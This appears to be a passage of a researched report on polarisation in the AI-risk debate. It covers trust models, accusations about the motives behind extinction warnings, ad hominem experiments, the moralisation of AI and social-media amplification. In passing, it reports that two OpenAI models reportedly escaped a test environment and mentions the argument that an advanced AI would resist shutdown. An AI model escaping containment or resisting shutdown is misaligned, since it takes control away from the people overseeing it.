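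A little mistrust may help even when everyone is honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* describes a model by Fazelpour and Steel in which members of different social groups trust each other's findings somewhat less than their own group's. On hard problems, this mistrust improved the community's results by keeping it from settling too early on a false answer.

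According to *Comment on Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, the trouble comes from trust that doesn't match how trustworthy people are. The simulated scientists assume that colleagues who disagree with them produce misleading evidence, and in the simulation that assumption is false. One reader objected that real people may slant their reports towards what they already believe, in which case distrusting those who disagree could work better than believing everybody. The AI debate gives listeners some reason for caution of this sort, since companies report on products they sell and critics choose which failures to publicise. (An accusation of bad motives, true or not, gives them one more.)

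*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes a listener who partly trusts a speaker. She still follows Bayes' rule, but applies it to a diluted version of the evidence. Suppose the listener from the worked example thinks half of such reports are genuine and half are coin flips. For her, the result has a probability of 0.55 if H is true and 0.40 if it is false, so she moves from 0.2 to about 0.26. That is close to where ordinary mistrust (m = 1) left her after hearing from the speaker at 0.8. But as long as she thinks some reports are genuine, enough of them will eventually persuade her. It is reasonable to be slow to believe an opponent, and this keeps the camps apart permanently only if people stop listening altogether.

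A reader has to work out how reliable a source is. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) distinguishes two ways of doing so. She can compare the source's reports with what later proved true, as doctors do when they check the accuracy of a pregnancy test. Or she can judge the reports by how well they fit her current beliefs, so that a man who tells her the Earth is flat loses credibility. People often have to use the second method because they never learn the truth.

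von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 people who judged sources by their own beliefs, and compared them with networks in which trust never changed. When the information from the world was right 66% of the time, the people who adjusted their trust learned faster at first, but the others overtook them. The reason was that adjusting trust made it more likely that groups would settle into opposed beliefs. Some people on the wrong side came to see certain sources as so reliably mistaken that a report against their view counted as evidence for it. They had no motive for believing this and were only following the rule for updating trust.

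For some claims about AI, people can judge a source by whether its predictions come true. If someone predicts that AI will be able to do a certain job by 2028, listeners can wait and see, then trust the forecaster more or less. But no one would be alive to confirm a correct prediction of human extinction, so people deciding whom to trust about it have to look at related forecasts or fall back on what they already believe.

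### What the models leave out

A simulation can show that mistrust is enough to split a group, but not that it caused any particular split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of result a "how-possibly" explanation. To show that the AI camps formed this way, researchers would have to find out how quickly people's trust falls in practice as their beliefs diverge, and whether it falls far enough for them to stop listening.

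The result holds under many changes to the model. O'Connor and Weatherall replaced their formula with others in which trust falls along a curve, and groups still split as long as there was some distance beyond which people ignored each other. Without such a distance, everyone eventually agreed, though this could take so long that the split was effectively permanent. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, compares three other models that work very differently. In one, people on a checkerboard copy neighbours who resemble them. In another, people estimate how reliable their sources are, and in the third, they average only the opinions close to their own. In all three, new information combined with unequal trust is enough to produce polarisation.

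Groups can also split without any mistrust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which scientists accept all of each other's data but can still become divided because they disagree about how strongly it supports the hypothesis. People arguing about AI often disagree in this way. For example, two people can agree that a language model passed a law exam but disagree about whether this shows that it can reason.

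Conformity is another possible cause. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), Weatherall and O'Connor found that wanting to act like one's colleagues could produce stable polarisation. They discuss Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor whose peers rejected his evidence that handwashing prevented deadly infections in new mothers. His peers may have thought him a quack and discounted his data, or they may have privately accepted the data but not wanted to stand out. The rejection looks much the same in both cases, but a more trusted messenger would help only if the cause was distrust.

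The models also contain very little argument. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) points out that in simulations of this type, the closest thing to an argument that people exchange is the results of trials. That suits claims about capability fairly well, because anyone can give an AI system a task and count how often it succeeds. The models fit disputes about extinction badly because there is no series of trials to report. Koçak and colleagues found that these disputes are mostly about causes and forecasts.

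Researchers also dispute whether the simulated scientists are rational. One reader of *Comment on Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* noticed that the scientists' conclusions depend on the order in which they hear the evidence, which should never happen under Bayes' rule. Suppose that a listener and two speakers all start with a credence of 0.5 in H, and m is 2. One speaker reports a result that is twice as likely if H is true, and the other reports one that is twice as likely if H is false. The two results should cancel out. But if the listener hears the result favoring H first, she moves to 0.67. Her credence is now further from the second speaker's, so she discounts the second result and ends at 0.56. If she hears the results in the reverse order, she ends at 0.44.

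Dorst's *Rational Polarization* objects more broadly that, under the standard Bayesian assumptions, polarisation that people can predict must be irrational, however they distribute their trust. *Polarization Is Not Standard Bayesian* explains that, under these assumptions, a rational person's belief today should equal the average of the beliefs she expects to hold later. If someone is about to join a circle of people who worry about AI, and she can tell that her p(doom) will be higher in a year, she should raise it now. But people do drift predictably towards their friends' opinions. Dorst concludes that the standard assumptions are wrong and that predictable polarisation can be rational. O'Connor and Weatherall claim that discounting distant colleagues is justifiable and that similar habits are widespread, but they do not claim that it is rational for an individual.

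### Who could change a listener's mind

If mistrust keeps the camps apart, more evidence from people they distrust won't help much, but evidence from someone else might. In the worked example, the speaker at 0.3 moved the listener almost as far as full trust would have, while the speaker at 0.8 couldn't move her at all when m was 2. For Lyme disease, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking independent researchers to review the evidence, perhaps through the US National Science Foundation. A reviewer at 0.5 would have some influence on people at both 0.2 and 0.8. AI research may have suitable reviewers, since half of the regular authors in Roytburg and Miller's data had published papers with keywords from both safety and ethics.

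A reviewer who reaches a firm conclusion may lose influence over the side that dislikes it, as the simulated scientist did with the doubter when her own belief rose to 0.88. Official corrections have a similar weakness. In *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief*, Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe (2024) modelled what people may reasonably infer when an authority declares a claim false. They note that in practice such a statement can have no effect or even drive people further apart. Someone who already suspects the authority of bias may take the statement as more evidence of it.

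Giving both sides equal space can also mislead readers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simulation in which journalists who tried to be fair by reporting the same number of results from each side of a controversy could spread misleading information. If nine studies in ten support one side, readers who see one from each side will think the evidence is balanced.

Listeners could also change how they decide whom to trust. O'Connor and Weatherall propose being wary of sources whose data persistently differ from most other people's, whatever those sources believe. Listeners would then distrust the tobacco committee, but not honest colleagues who merely disagree with them. This is harder than checking whether somebody is on one's own side, and it would fail if most sources shared the same error.

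The simplest remedy, suggested by another reader of the LessWrong post, is for people who distrust everyone else to run the experiment themselves. In the simulation, scientists accept their own results in full, but those who favour A never try B. The reader argued that the group would probably agree much sooner if they tried it occasionally. A programmer who doubts the reports about AI coding tools can likewise use one on her own project for a few weeks.

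## What happens when the argument turns to motives and morals?

Nobody can directly test a warning of extinction, so people often question the speaker's motives. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic employee whose warning spread across X in September 2026, announced his resignation on 8 September. Within days, commentators on the left and the right were claiming that such warnings had a hidden purpose.

### Stories about motives

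Many critics on the left call the warnings hype. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction advertises the technology's power. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who issue these warnings are really saying their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, adds that stories of "rogue" AI agents attract press coverage.

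Other critics call the warnings a distraction. Bode (2026) argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the press's obsession with doomsday hides a deadlier problem: the agencies responsible for protecting the public no longer work. Critics also accuse companies of seeking regulatory capture by talking up the danger so that governments will let only a few large, well-connected firms build AI. Alexander considers this the most popular of the stories.

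Accelerationists and industry figures make accusations too, mostly against safety groups. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, separately alleged that some safety advocates were acting in their own interest or for billionaires behind the scenes. The safety groups called these allegations intimidation.

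The catastrophe camp tells similar stories about its opponents. Alexander mentions in passing that LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) calls the psychologist's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Levine, defending the safety groups, says that people who blame them for starting the conflict are treating unregulated industry as the natural order. Some in the camp also suspect their own side, because many safety researchers have worked for AI companies and stand to profit from them.

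In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was attacking safety advocates after Coxon resigned. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets, identify dozens of accounts, and sort their posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some tied AI safety to the "woke left", and others criticised METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Every line of attack spiked right after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or industry-backed political groups. Donald Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

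Johnston concludes that the accusation of running an influence campaign fits the accusers at least as well as the accused. The tweets show that people with industry ties wrote many of the posts, but are weaker evidence that those people coordinated. Coxon's thread reached so many people that dozens of annoyed readers could have reacted to it separately and produced the same spike. Johnston also found frequent posters with no known industry ties, including some on the left who dismiss the warnings as industry hype. Because the searches looked for attacks on safety advocates, they can't show whether the advocates' side was any less organised.

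### Is AI safety a corporate plot?

Alexander answered the hype, distraction and capture stories together in October 2026, calling them all "clearly false". He had three arguments.

Alexander began with people who have nothing to sell, such as the worried academics in the AI Impacts survey. Others risked or gave up money to issue their warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions. Alexander concluded that people outside the companies are just as worried as people inside them. The AI Impacts figures don't compare the two groups, but Field's small survey did, and its industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, which is the opposite of what the hype story predicts.

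Alexander next argued that company leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei discussed the danger with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. The record of that conversation is 62 pages long. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. So Amodei did not invent his fear to sell Anthropic's products. But a sincere fear can later become commercially useful, and a company can choose when to talk about it.

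His last argument was that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". In the weeks after Coxon's resignation, many lawmakers began calling for regulation, which few companies want from their advertising, so he has some support. But Jacobin points out that years of warnings haven't hurt business. The hype explanation could also be true without a clever plan, if investors who hear that AI is dangerous conclude that it is powerful.

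A critic could accept all three arguments and still say that money and interest are fair evidence about a source. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI argues that philosophers should disclose industry funding. The philosopher takes none, but admits to reaching the sort of conclusions the industry would like, and says readers would have a right to know if the philosopher began accepting its money. Disclosure matters for safety groups too, because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, and some of that money may go to organisations meant to monitor companies like Anthropic.

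Readers can also judge people by what they do. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (September 2026) called Amodei's proposals for slowing down "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is troubled by people who sincerely believe AI could soon destroy the world and still build it at full speed. He criticizes a plan he attributes to Alexander, in which the more careful companies race ahead, build dangerous AI first, and use their lead to make it safe. He thinks this plan sounds wiser than the openly domineering talk of some technology entrepreneurs but is the same in practice.

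That objection would stand even if everyone involved were sincere. So would the argument in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. A licence that costs millions of dollars will favour large companies whether people proposed it out of fear or greed.

### When a motive bears on a claim

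A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. If a company reports what an unreleased model did in a private test, outsiders can't repeat the test, so the company's interest in the result is relevant. But anyone can examine the argument that an advanced AI would resist being switched off, and its quality doesn't depend on who makes it. Published experiments are somewhere in between, because other researchers can repeat them, but a company may have published only the impressive ones.

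Discovering a motive can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger is real. She believes an independent expert would warn about it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, so hearing such a warning should raise her estimate to 50%. She believes a company with something to sell would issue the warning 90% of the time in either case, so the company's warning should leave her estimate at 20%. Dropping to 5% because "they're only saying it to sell software" would be a mistake. Similarly, LeCun's company gives her a reason to rely less on his reassurances, but no reason to become more afraid.

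Bode introduces Coxon as a 27-year-old who had been at Anthropic for "all of four months", and puts "AI researcher" in quotation marks. Four months limits what Coxon could have seen inside the company, but his age has nothing to do with whether he is right. Remarks like this can sound fairer than they are. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* discusses one explanation, that a personal attack looks more reasonable when it resembles a legitimate challenge to someone's authority.

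### Experiments on attacking scientists

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared attacks on research with attacks on the researcher. They tested 439 American college students, then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from across the United States. Participants read scientific claims that were invented or obscure, so that few would already have an opinion about them. In one, a Dr. Martinez claimed that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers.

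Each participant saw six claims alone and six followed by a sentence of criticism. (Another 12 items disguised the purpose of the study.) Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale and were told to judge whether it was true, not what they thought of the scientist. The table shows how many points each criticism took off the average rating.

| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
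| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's university had low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues thought the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The differences among the first four criticisms were not statistically significant, and the last two had no significant effect. Learning that Dr. Martinez had been a paid consultant to the foot powder's maker lowered people's confidence in the powder about as much as learning that his study had no control group. Barnes and colleagues had expected the missing control group to do more damage. Arguably it should have, because a study without a control group can't show that the powder had any effect, while a paid consultant may still have run a good study.

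Alleging a conflict of interest is an easy way to attack a claim because the critic doesn't have to read the research. Barnes and colleagues note that the claim that biomedical research is full of such conflicts appears on 91% of anti-vaccine websites.

But the experiment favoured the attacker, because participants had no prior opinion to defend and read each criticism as an established fact. Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Attacking science on social media*, used conditions closer to an argument on X. They showed 144 people in Germany, mostly students, mock Facebook posts about studies of homeopathy, genetically modified food, crime by refugees, and childhood vaccination. Under each post, a user said that the study couldn't be taken seriously because of the researchers' incompetence, their conflicts of interest, their methods, or the complexity of the subject. A second study, with 160 people,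 presented the commenters as scientists.

Gierth and Bromme measured epistemic trust, the willingness to rely on a speaker for knowledge, by asking how expert, honest and well-meaning the researchers seemed. In both studies, people rated the researchers' integrity lowest after reading a comment about motives, although in each study this rating differed significantly from the rating for only one of the other three comment types. The type of comment did not affect how expert the researchers seemed or how far people agreed with the claim. People's existing views on the topic were the strongest predictor of every outcome. Every group saw a critical comment, so all the comment types may have done some damage that comparing them could not reveal.

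The two experiments together suggest that the effect of attacking someone's motives depends on whether readers have already made up their minds. A newcomer who learns of a documented conflict of interest may believe the claim less, while someone with a settled view who reads a stranger's accusation will probably keep that view and think a little worse of the researcher. Many participants in the AI debate have settled views, so such accusations would increase dislike and distrust without changing their p(doom).

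People also agreed more with comments about motives when the topic was vaccination or homeopathy than when it was modified food or refugee crime. Gierth and Bromme suggest this is because the German public has heard a lot about the influence of drug companies. AI companies are just as visible, so people may readily believe accusations about their motives too.

### When AI becomes a moral question

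Accusing someone of bad motives is a moral judgement about that person, and people can also make moral judgements about the technology. Moralisation means coming to treat a question as one of right and wrong, so that benefits and drawbacks no longer change the answer.

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues looked for moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used it about as much as headlines about genetically modified organisms and vaccines, and the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. These findings describe how journalists write and may not reflect what their readers think.

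The team therefore also surveyed representative samples of Americans about particular uses of AI, including art, legal work and romantic companionship. Most people had no objection, though between 6% and 44% were opposed, depending on the use. Most opponents said they would still be opposed even if AI proved safe and beneficial. In an earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents said this about three of the four uses studied.

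These answers are hard to interpret. The question asks people to imagine that AI has proved beneficial, and someone who distrusts AI companies may not be able to imagine believing the proof. Her "no" would then be source discounting. People are also poor judges of what would change their minds.

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues then asked whether people judge each use of AI separately. They found that people who opposed one use tended to oppose the rest, even though the reasons for opposing each can be unrelated. Someone might object to AI art because it imitates living artists, for example, and to legal AI because it invents court cases. The model that best fitted the answers had a single "latent factor", meaning one hidden variable that influences all of them. The team interprets this factor as a general moral feeling about AI, but the statistics can't confirm that, because a general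 distrust of technology companies would also make the answers rise and fall together.

The last study brought participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI would help them. Use of AI was 42% lower for each standard deviation higher a participant had scored on moralisation. So people acted on their survey answers even when it meant giving up a benefit. This doesn't show that moral conviction was the cause, since someone who disliked AI for practical reasons in the first survey could still dislike it a year and a half later. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) gives more weight to the risks and benefits people see in each use, and examines whether their judgements change with experience. If they do, opposition to AI is less fixed than opponents believe.

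People who moralised AI usually gave practical reasons for opposing it. This could explain why some arguments never end. A colleague objects to data centres' water use, and when she sees figures showing that the amount is small, she objects to AI's errors, and then to the loss of craft. But she may have three separate objections. Telling her that her reasons are only a cover for her feelings is another claim about motives, and it doesn't show whether the reasons are good.

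### Refusing on principle

Refusing to weigh harms against benefits can be reasonable. Most people would oppose torturing animals for entertainment even if a survey found that audiences loved it, and few would call them closed-minded. Likewise, if an artist objects that a company used her work without permission, telling her how useful the resulting tool is doesn't answer her objection.

In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), the psychologist Oldemburgo de Mello agrees that a principled refusal of AI could be reasonable, and asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moralisation works. Her worry is mostly practical. She had argued in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026) that good AI policy needs AI's fiercest critics to take part. When readers objected, she replied that she did not want them to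 give up their moral views. She said that AI companies have money and lobbyists, and can easily dismiss critics who get their facts wrong.

Michael Inzlicht, her doctoral supervisor and co-author, goes further and thinks people should moralise as little as possible, because strong moral intuitions have led majorities to condemn homosexuality. Inzlicht has a position in the debate himself. Introducing the first essay, he called AI "normal technology" and complained that "otherwise smart people lose their minds" when somebody praises it. His position is a reason to check how the team worded its questions, but not to throw out the answers.

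One reader made a more damaging objection to Oldemburgo de Mello's suggestion that keeping the fiercest critics in the conversation is harder than getting AI's champions to build responsibly. Her studies measured how firmly the public opposes AI and contain no evidence about how willing companies are to put responsibility before profit.

### Do researchers and engineers react the same way?

The participants in these experiments and surveys were students and members of the public. AI researchers can check methods for themselves, so they might rely less on clues about motive. Barnes and colleagues mention an earlier study in which scientists rated the quality of a researcher's methods as far more important to credibility than the source of funding. But those scientists reported what they thought mattered, while the foot-powder experiment measured what changed people's minds. Expertise also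 helps less with claims about extinction, where researchers may have to judge the speaker, as everyone else does.

Moralisation probably explains only a small part of researchers' disagreements, since few of the disagreements about extinction in the podcasts Koçak and colleagues studied were over values. It is more likely to explain why some programmers refuse to use AI tools, particularly those who object to how companies gathered the training data, an objection that better code from the tools would not answer.

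Refusers may also think less of colleagues who use the tools. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports four studies, with 1,219 people in three countries, in which participants judged people who used AI for a task to have lower moral character than people who did it without AI. According to the paper's title, beliefs about effort explain this. Programmers have long used software to save effort, so they may be more forgiving.

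People in the catastrophe camp more often object morally to building AI than to using it. Coxon, for example, said that Anthropic was "gambling with our lives". However angry he sounds, he may still be weighing risks against benefits. If he would accept Anthropic's work once the odds of disaster were low enough, he is not moralising in the psychologists' sense, and evidence about the odds could change his mind.

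## Do online platforms reward provocation?

Coxon's resignation post got over 100 million views on X within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two earlier resignation posts that gave similar warnings. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, warned that "the world is in peril", and his post got about 1 million views in 48 hours.

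A common explanation for such differences is that platforms reward provocation through a feedback loop. A provocative post draws replies and reposts. The platform's ranking algorithm, which chooses what each user sees, treats those reactions as a sign of interest and shows the post to more people. The author and other users notice what gets attention and write more of it, while fewer people see moderate posts. Researchers have mostly tested the steps in this loop separately. Most of their studies concern American party politics, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to arguments about AI.

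### What people share

Brady, Wills and colleagues collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change for *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017). They used word lists to count "moral-emotional" words, such as "hate", which express both a moral judgement and a feeling. Each additional such word was associated with about 20% more retweets. Words that were only moral or only emotional had a weaker association with retweets, and sometimes none.

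Tweets didn't need hostile language to spread. When Brady and colleagues collected tweets about same-sex marriage, people online were mostly celebrating it. Each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets, and each negative one with 13% fewer. On climate change, only negative words were associated with more retweets. People seem to have shared whatever suited the mood of the discussion. For gun control and climate change, the link between moral-emotional words and retweets was also stronger among people who shared the tweet's author's politics than among opponents.

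Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) objected in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* that this kind of analysis is unreliable on such large, noisy datasets. To make the point, they invented "XYZ contagion", the absurd theory that messages spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The letters predicted wider sharing in four of their six datasets, according to a passage quoted on MindBlog (2022). The moral-emotional theory did no better than XYZ in a series of tests, which included predicting the spread of messages that had not been used to fit the models.

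Members of the original team replied in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). They repeated the 2017 analysis on 849,266 messages, using a method they had committed to in advance, and found 15% more sharing per word. When they pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, the increase was about 12%, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. The association is probably real but smaller than first estimated, and it still doesn't show that the words cause the sharing, because people may use stronger language about events that others would have shared anyway.

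Mentioning the other side is more strongly associated with sharing than using moral-emotional words is. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news organisations and members of Congress. Each word referring to the opposing party or its politicians was associated with about 67% higher odds of a share on average, compared with 5% to 17% for each moral-emotional word. On Facebook, posts that mentioned the other side also received many more "angry" and "haha" reactions.

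This result is less clearly about hostility than the paper's title suggests, because Rathje and colleagues counted every mention of the other side, including neutral ones. One of the most widely shared posts in their data just announced, in capital letters, that President Trump had been impeached. The effect also varied widely, from 29% per word for conservative news outlets to 180% for Republican members of Congress, both on Twitter. Politicians have unusually partisan followers, which may explain why the effect was larger for them.

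In the AI debate, the equivalent would be a post about "doomers" or "boosters", or a title such as "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts", a programmer's essay in favour of AI coding tools. But researchers and engineers may not share posts for the same reasons as voters. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* examined tweets about COVID-19 research articles, which are arguably closer to technical arguments about AI. Each positive word was associated with 7.5% more retweets, and negative words made no measurable difference.

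### What the ranking algorithm adds

In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply, retweet or spend at least two minutes on a tweet. A reply counted as engagement even if it called the tweet idiotic.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied what this kind of ranking selects. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked the person to rate every tweet.

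The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation here is the typical amount by which a tweet in the chronological feed differed from that feed's average.) Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users also felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets the algorithm chose.

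Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each user had asked to see more of. It contained less anger and fewer attacks on the user's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side. So the algorithm isn't the only cause of hostile feeds, because people will choose some hostility when asked what they want.

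The audit covered two weeks, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Platforms also change their algorithms often, so X may rank posts differently now.

An audit can show what an algorithm selects, but showing how the selection affects people takes an experiment. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes one run on X during the 2024 presidential campaign without the company's help. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. For a week, the extension moved such posts down in some people's feeds and added more to others'. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

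People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years' worth of the trend in American public opinion. Adding hostile posts may be more powerful than removing them, since a 23% increase in exposure changed feelings about as much as a 91% cut. The follow-up survey came the day after the experiment, so the effect may have faded soon afterwards.

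*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), the paper's earlier version, reports that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. That result doesn't fit the loop well, but it could be a side effect of the ranking. If X mostly shows people posts it expects them to react to, the moderate posts in a feed are unusually interesting, and comparing them with hostile posts would hide any advantage hostility has. Or people may react to politics in general, and hostility may add little. Piccardi and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and it can't settle the question.

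They also found that showing people fewer hostile posts made no measurable difference to how much they used the site or how much they liked and reposted what they saw there. If this holds over longer periods, a platform could reduce hostility without losing much business.

### What writers learn

The loop also requires people to change what they write. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained software to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users (*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, 2021). Their statistical model predicted that a user who normally got five likes and shares per tweet, but received ten for an outraged one, would express 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The estimate accounts for people tweeting more of everything when they get more feedback.

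The effect is small, but it might build up over time or matter more for people with large followings, whose feedback can jump by much more than double. Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 240 people on a simulated version of Twitter, and positive feedback again led to more outrage, which supports the view that feedback causes the change. About half of the real users were chosen because they had tweeted about an airline that forced a passenger off an overbooked plane. The effect was about the same for them as for people who had tweeted about a Supreme Court nomination, so it probably isn't limited to people who follow politics closely.

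Likes mattered less to users in ideologically extreme networks. Outrage was already common there, and people seemed to copy what others around them posted. A newcomer to an AI camp might likewise pick up its way of talking about opponents without getting likes for it. Brady, Luo and colleagues found that readers tend to overestimate how angry an author is, so newcomers may even copy more anger than authors feel.

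The evidence that moderate posts go unseen is less direct. In the 2017 data, at least 70% of the tweets on each topic got no retweets, so most posts spread little, whatever their tone. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models played 13,835 users. Placing news posts prominently in the feed increased engagement with news more than adding news posts or attaching a celebrity's name. If real users behave the same way, a moderate post that the algorithm places low in the feed will lose most of its readers, however good it is.

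### Division without an algorithm

Guess and colleagues (2023), cited by Milli and colleagues, ran an experiment on Facebook and Instagram to measure how the ranking algorithms affected people's dislike of the other party. They found no significant effect over periods of up to three months. This suggests that ranking isn't the main cause of that dislike, but an experiment of this kind changes only what its participants see. If years of ranking have already led other people to write angrier posts, those posts will appear in a chronological feed too.

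In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a simulated platform from scratch with 500 users, all played by a language model. They gave each user a biography based on a real respondent to an American election survey. The users could post about the news, repost other users' posts and follow each other.

The users soon divided by party. On average, about 92% of follows were between users of the same party. The top 10% of posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users also tended to have more followers, but the correlation was weak (0.11).

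Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. Their basic platform did have a simple one, since half of each user's feed consisted of popular posts by people the user didn't follow. The better test is the version that showed those posts in chronological order instead. Attention became much more equal, and the most-followed user averaged 56 followers instead of 203. But users still divided by party just as strongly, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger.

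The researchers think reposting causes the division. When people repost something that provokes them, their followers discover its author, and some follow that author too. People's reactions therefore decide who becomes visible, even if the platform doesn't rank posts. The best of the six remedies they tried prioritized posts that showed empathy or reasoning. It reduced the share of links within parties only to about 87%, and it concentrated attention on a small number of posts.

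A language model told to play a Republican may follow other Republicans because it has learned a stereotype, and real people may be less predictable. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge the risk of such biases and call their findings a starting point. Like the models of mistrust, the simulation shows only that a proposed cause could be enough to produce the effect, in this case reposting and following.

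Some hostility also comes from the people themselves. The political scientists Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen found that people who are hostile in political discussions online are hostile offline too. In *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, a study of 532,197 comments on online petitions, Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) found that people who gave their names were more aggressive during waves of public outrage than those who didn't, so anonymity isn't a good explanation. Platforms may therefore give hostile people a larger audience more than they make people hostile.

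### Why Coxon's post spread

The difference between Coxon's audience and Leike's is far too large for wording alone to explain. Coxon got about 16 times as many views. If each moral-emotional word added 20%, the 2017 estimate, his post would have needed about 15 more of them than Leike's. At 12% per word it would have needed about 25. (This is only a rough guide, because the studies counted shares of political posts and these figures are views.)

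Coxon's post also wasn't obviously more provocative than its predecessors. He bluntly accused two companies of recklessness, but he didn't mock anyone. Gizmodo expressed amazement at the size of the reaction to what it called "not-at-all breaking news", and reported that Coxon acknowledged he wasn't revealing any secrets.

Much else changed between the three resignations. Lichtenberg points above all to the public backlash against data centres, which hardly existed in May 2024. Opponents first became a majority in February and March 2026, around the time of Sharma's post. By September, polls found that at least 71% of Americans opposed building a data centre near them. AI company employees also signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment.

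Coxon's colleagues also backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, and another Anthropic researcher called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". These reactions may have spread the post further, but they were partly a result of its spread. The same is true of the news that Coxon had left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares. This made him more credible, but the post already had over 115 million views when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it.

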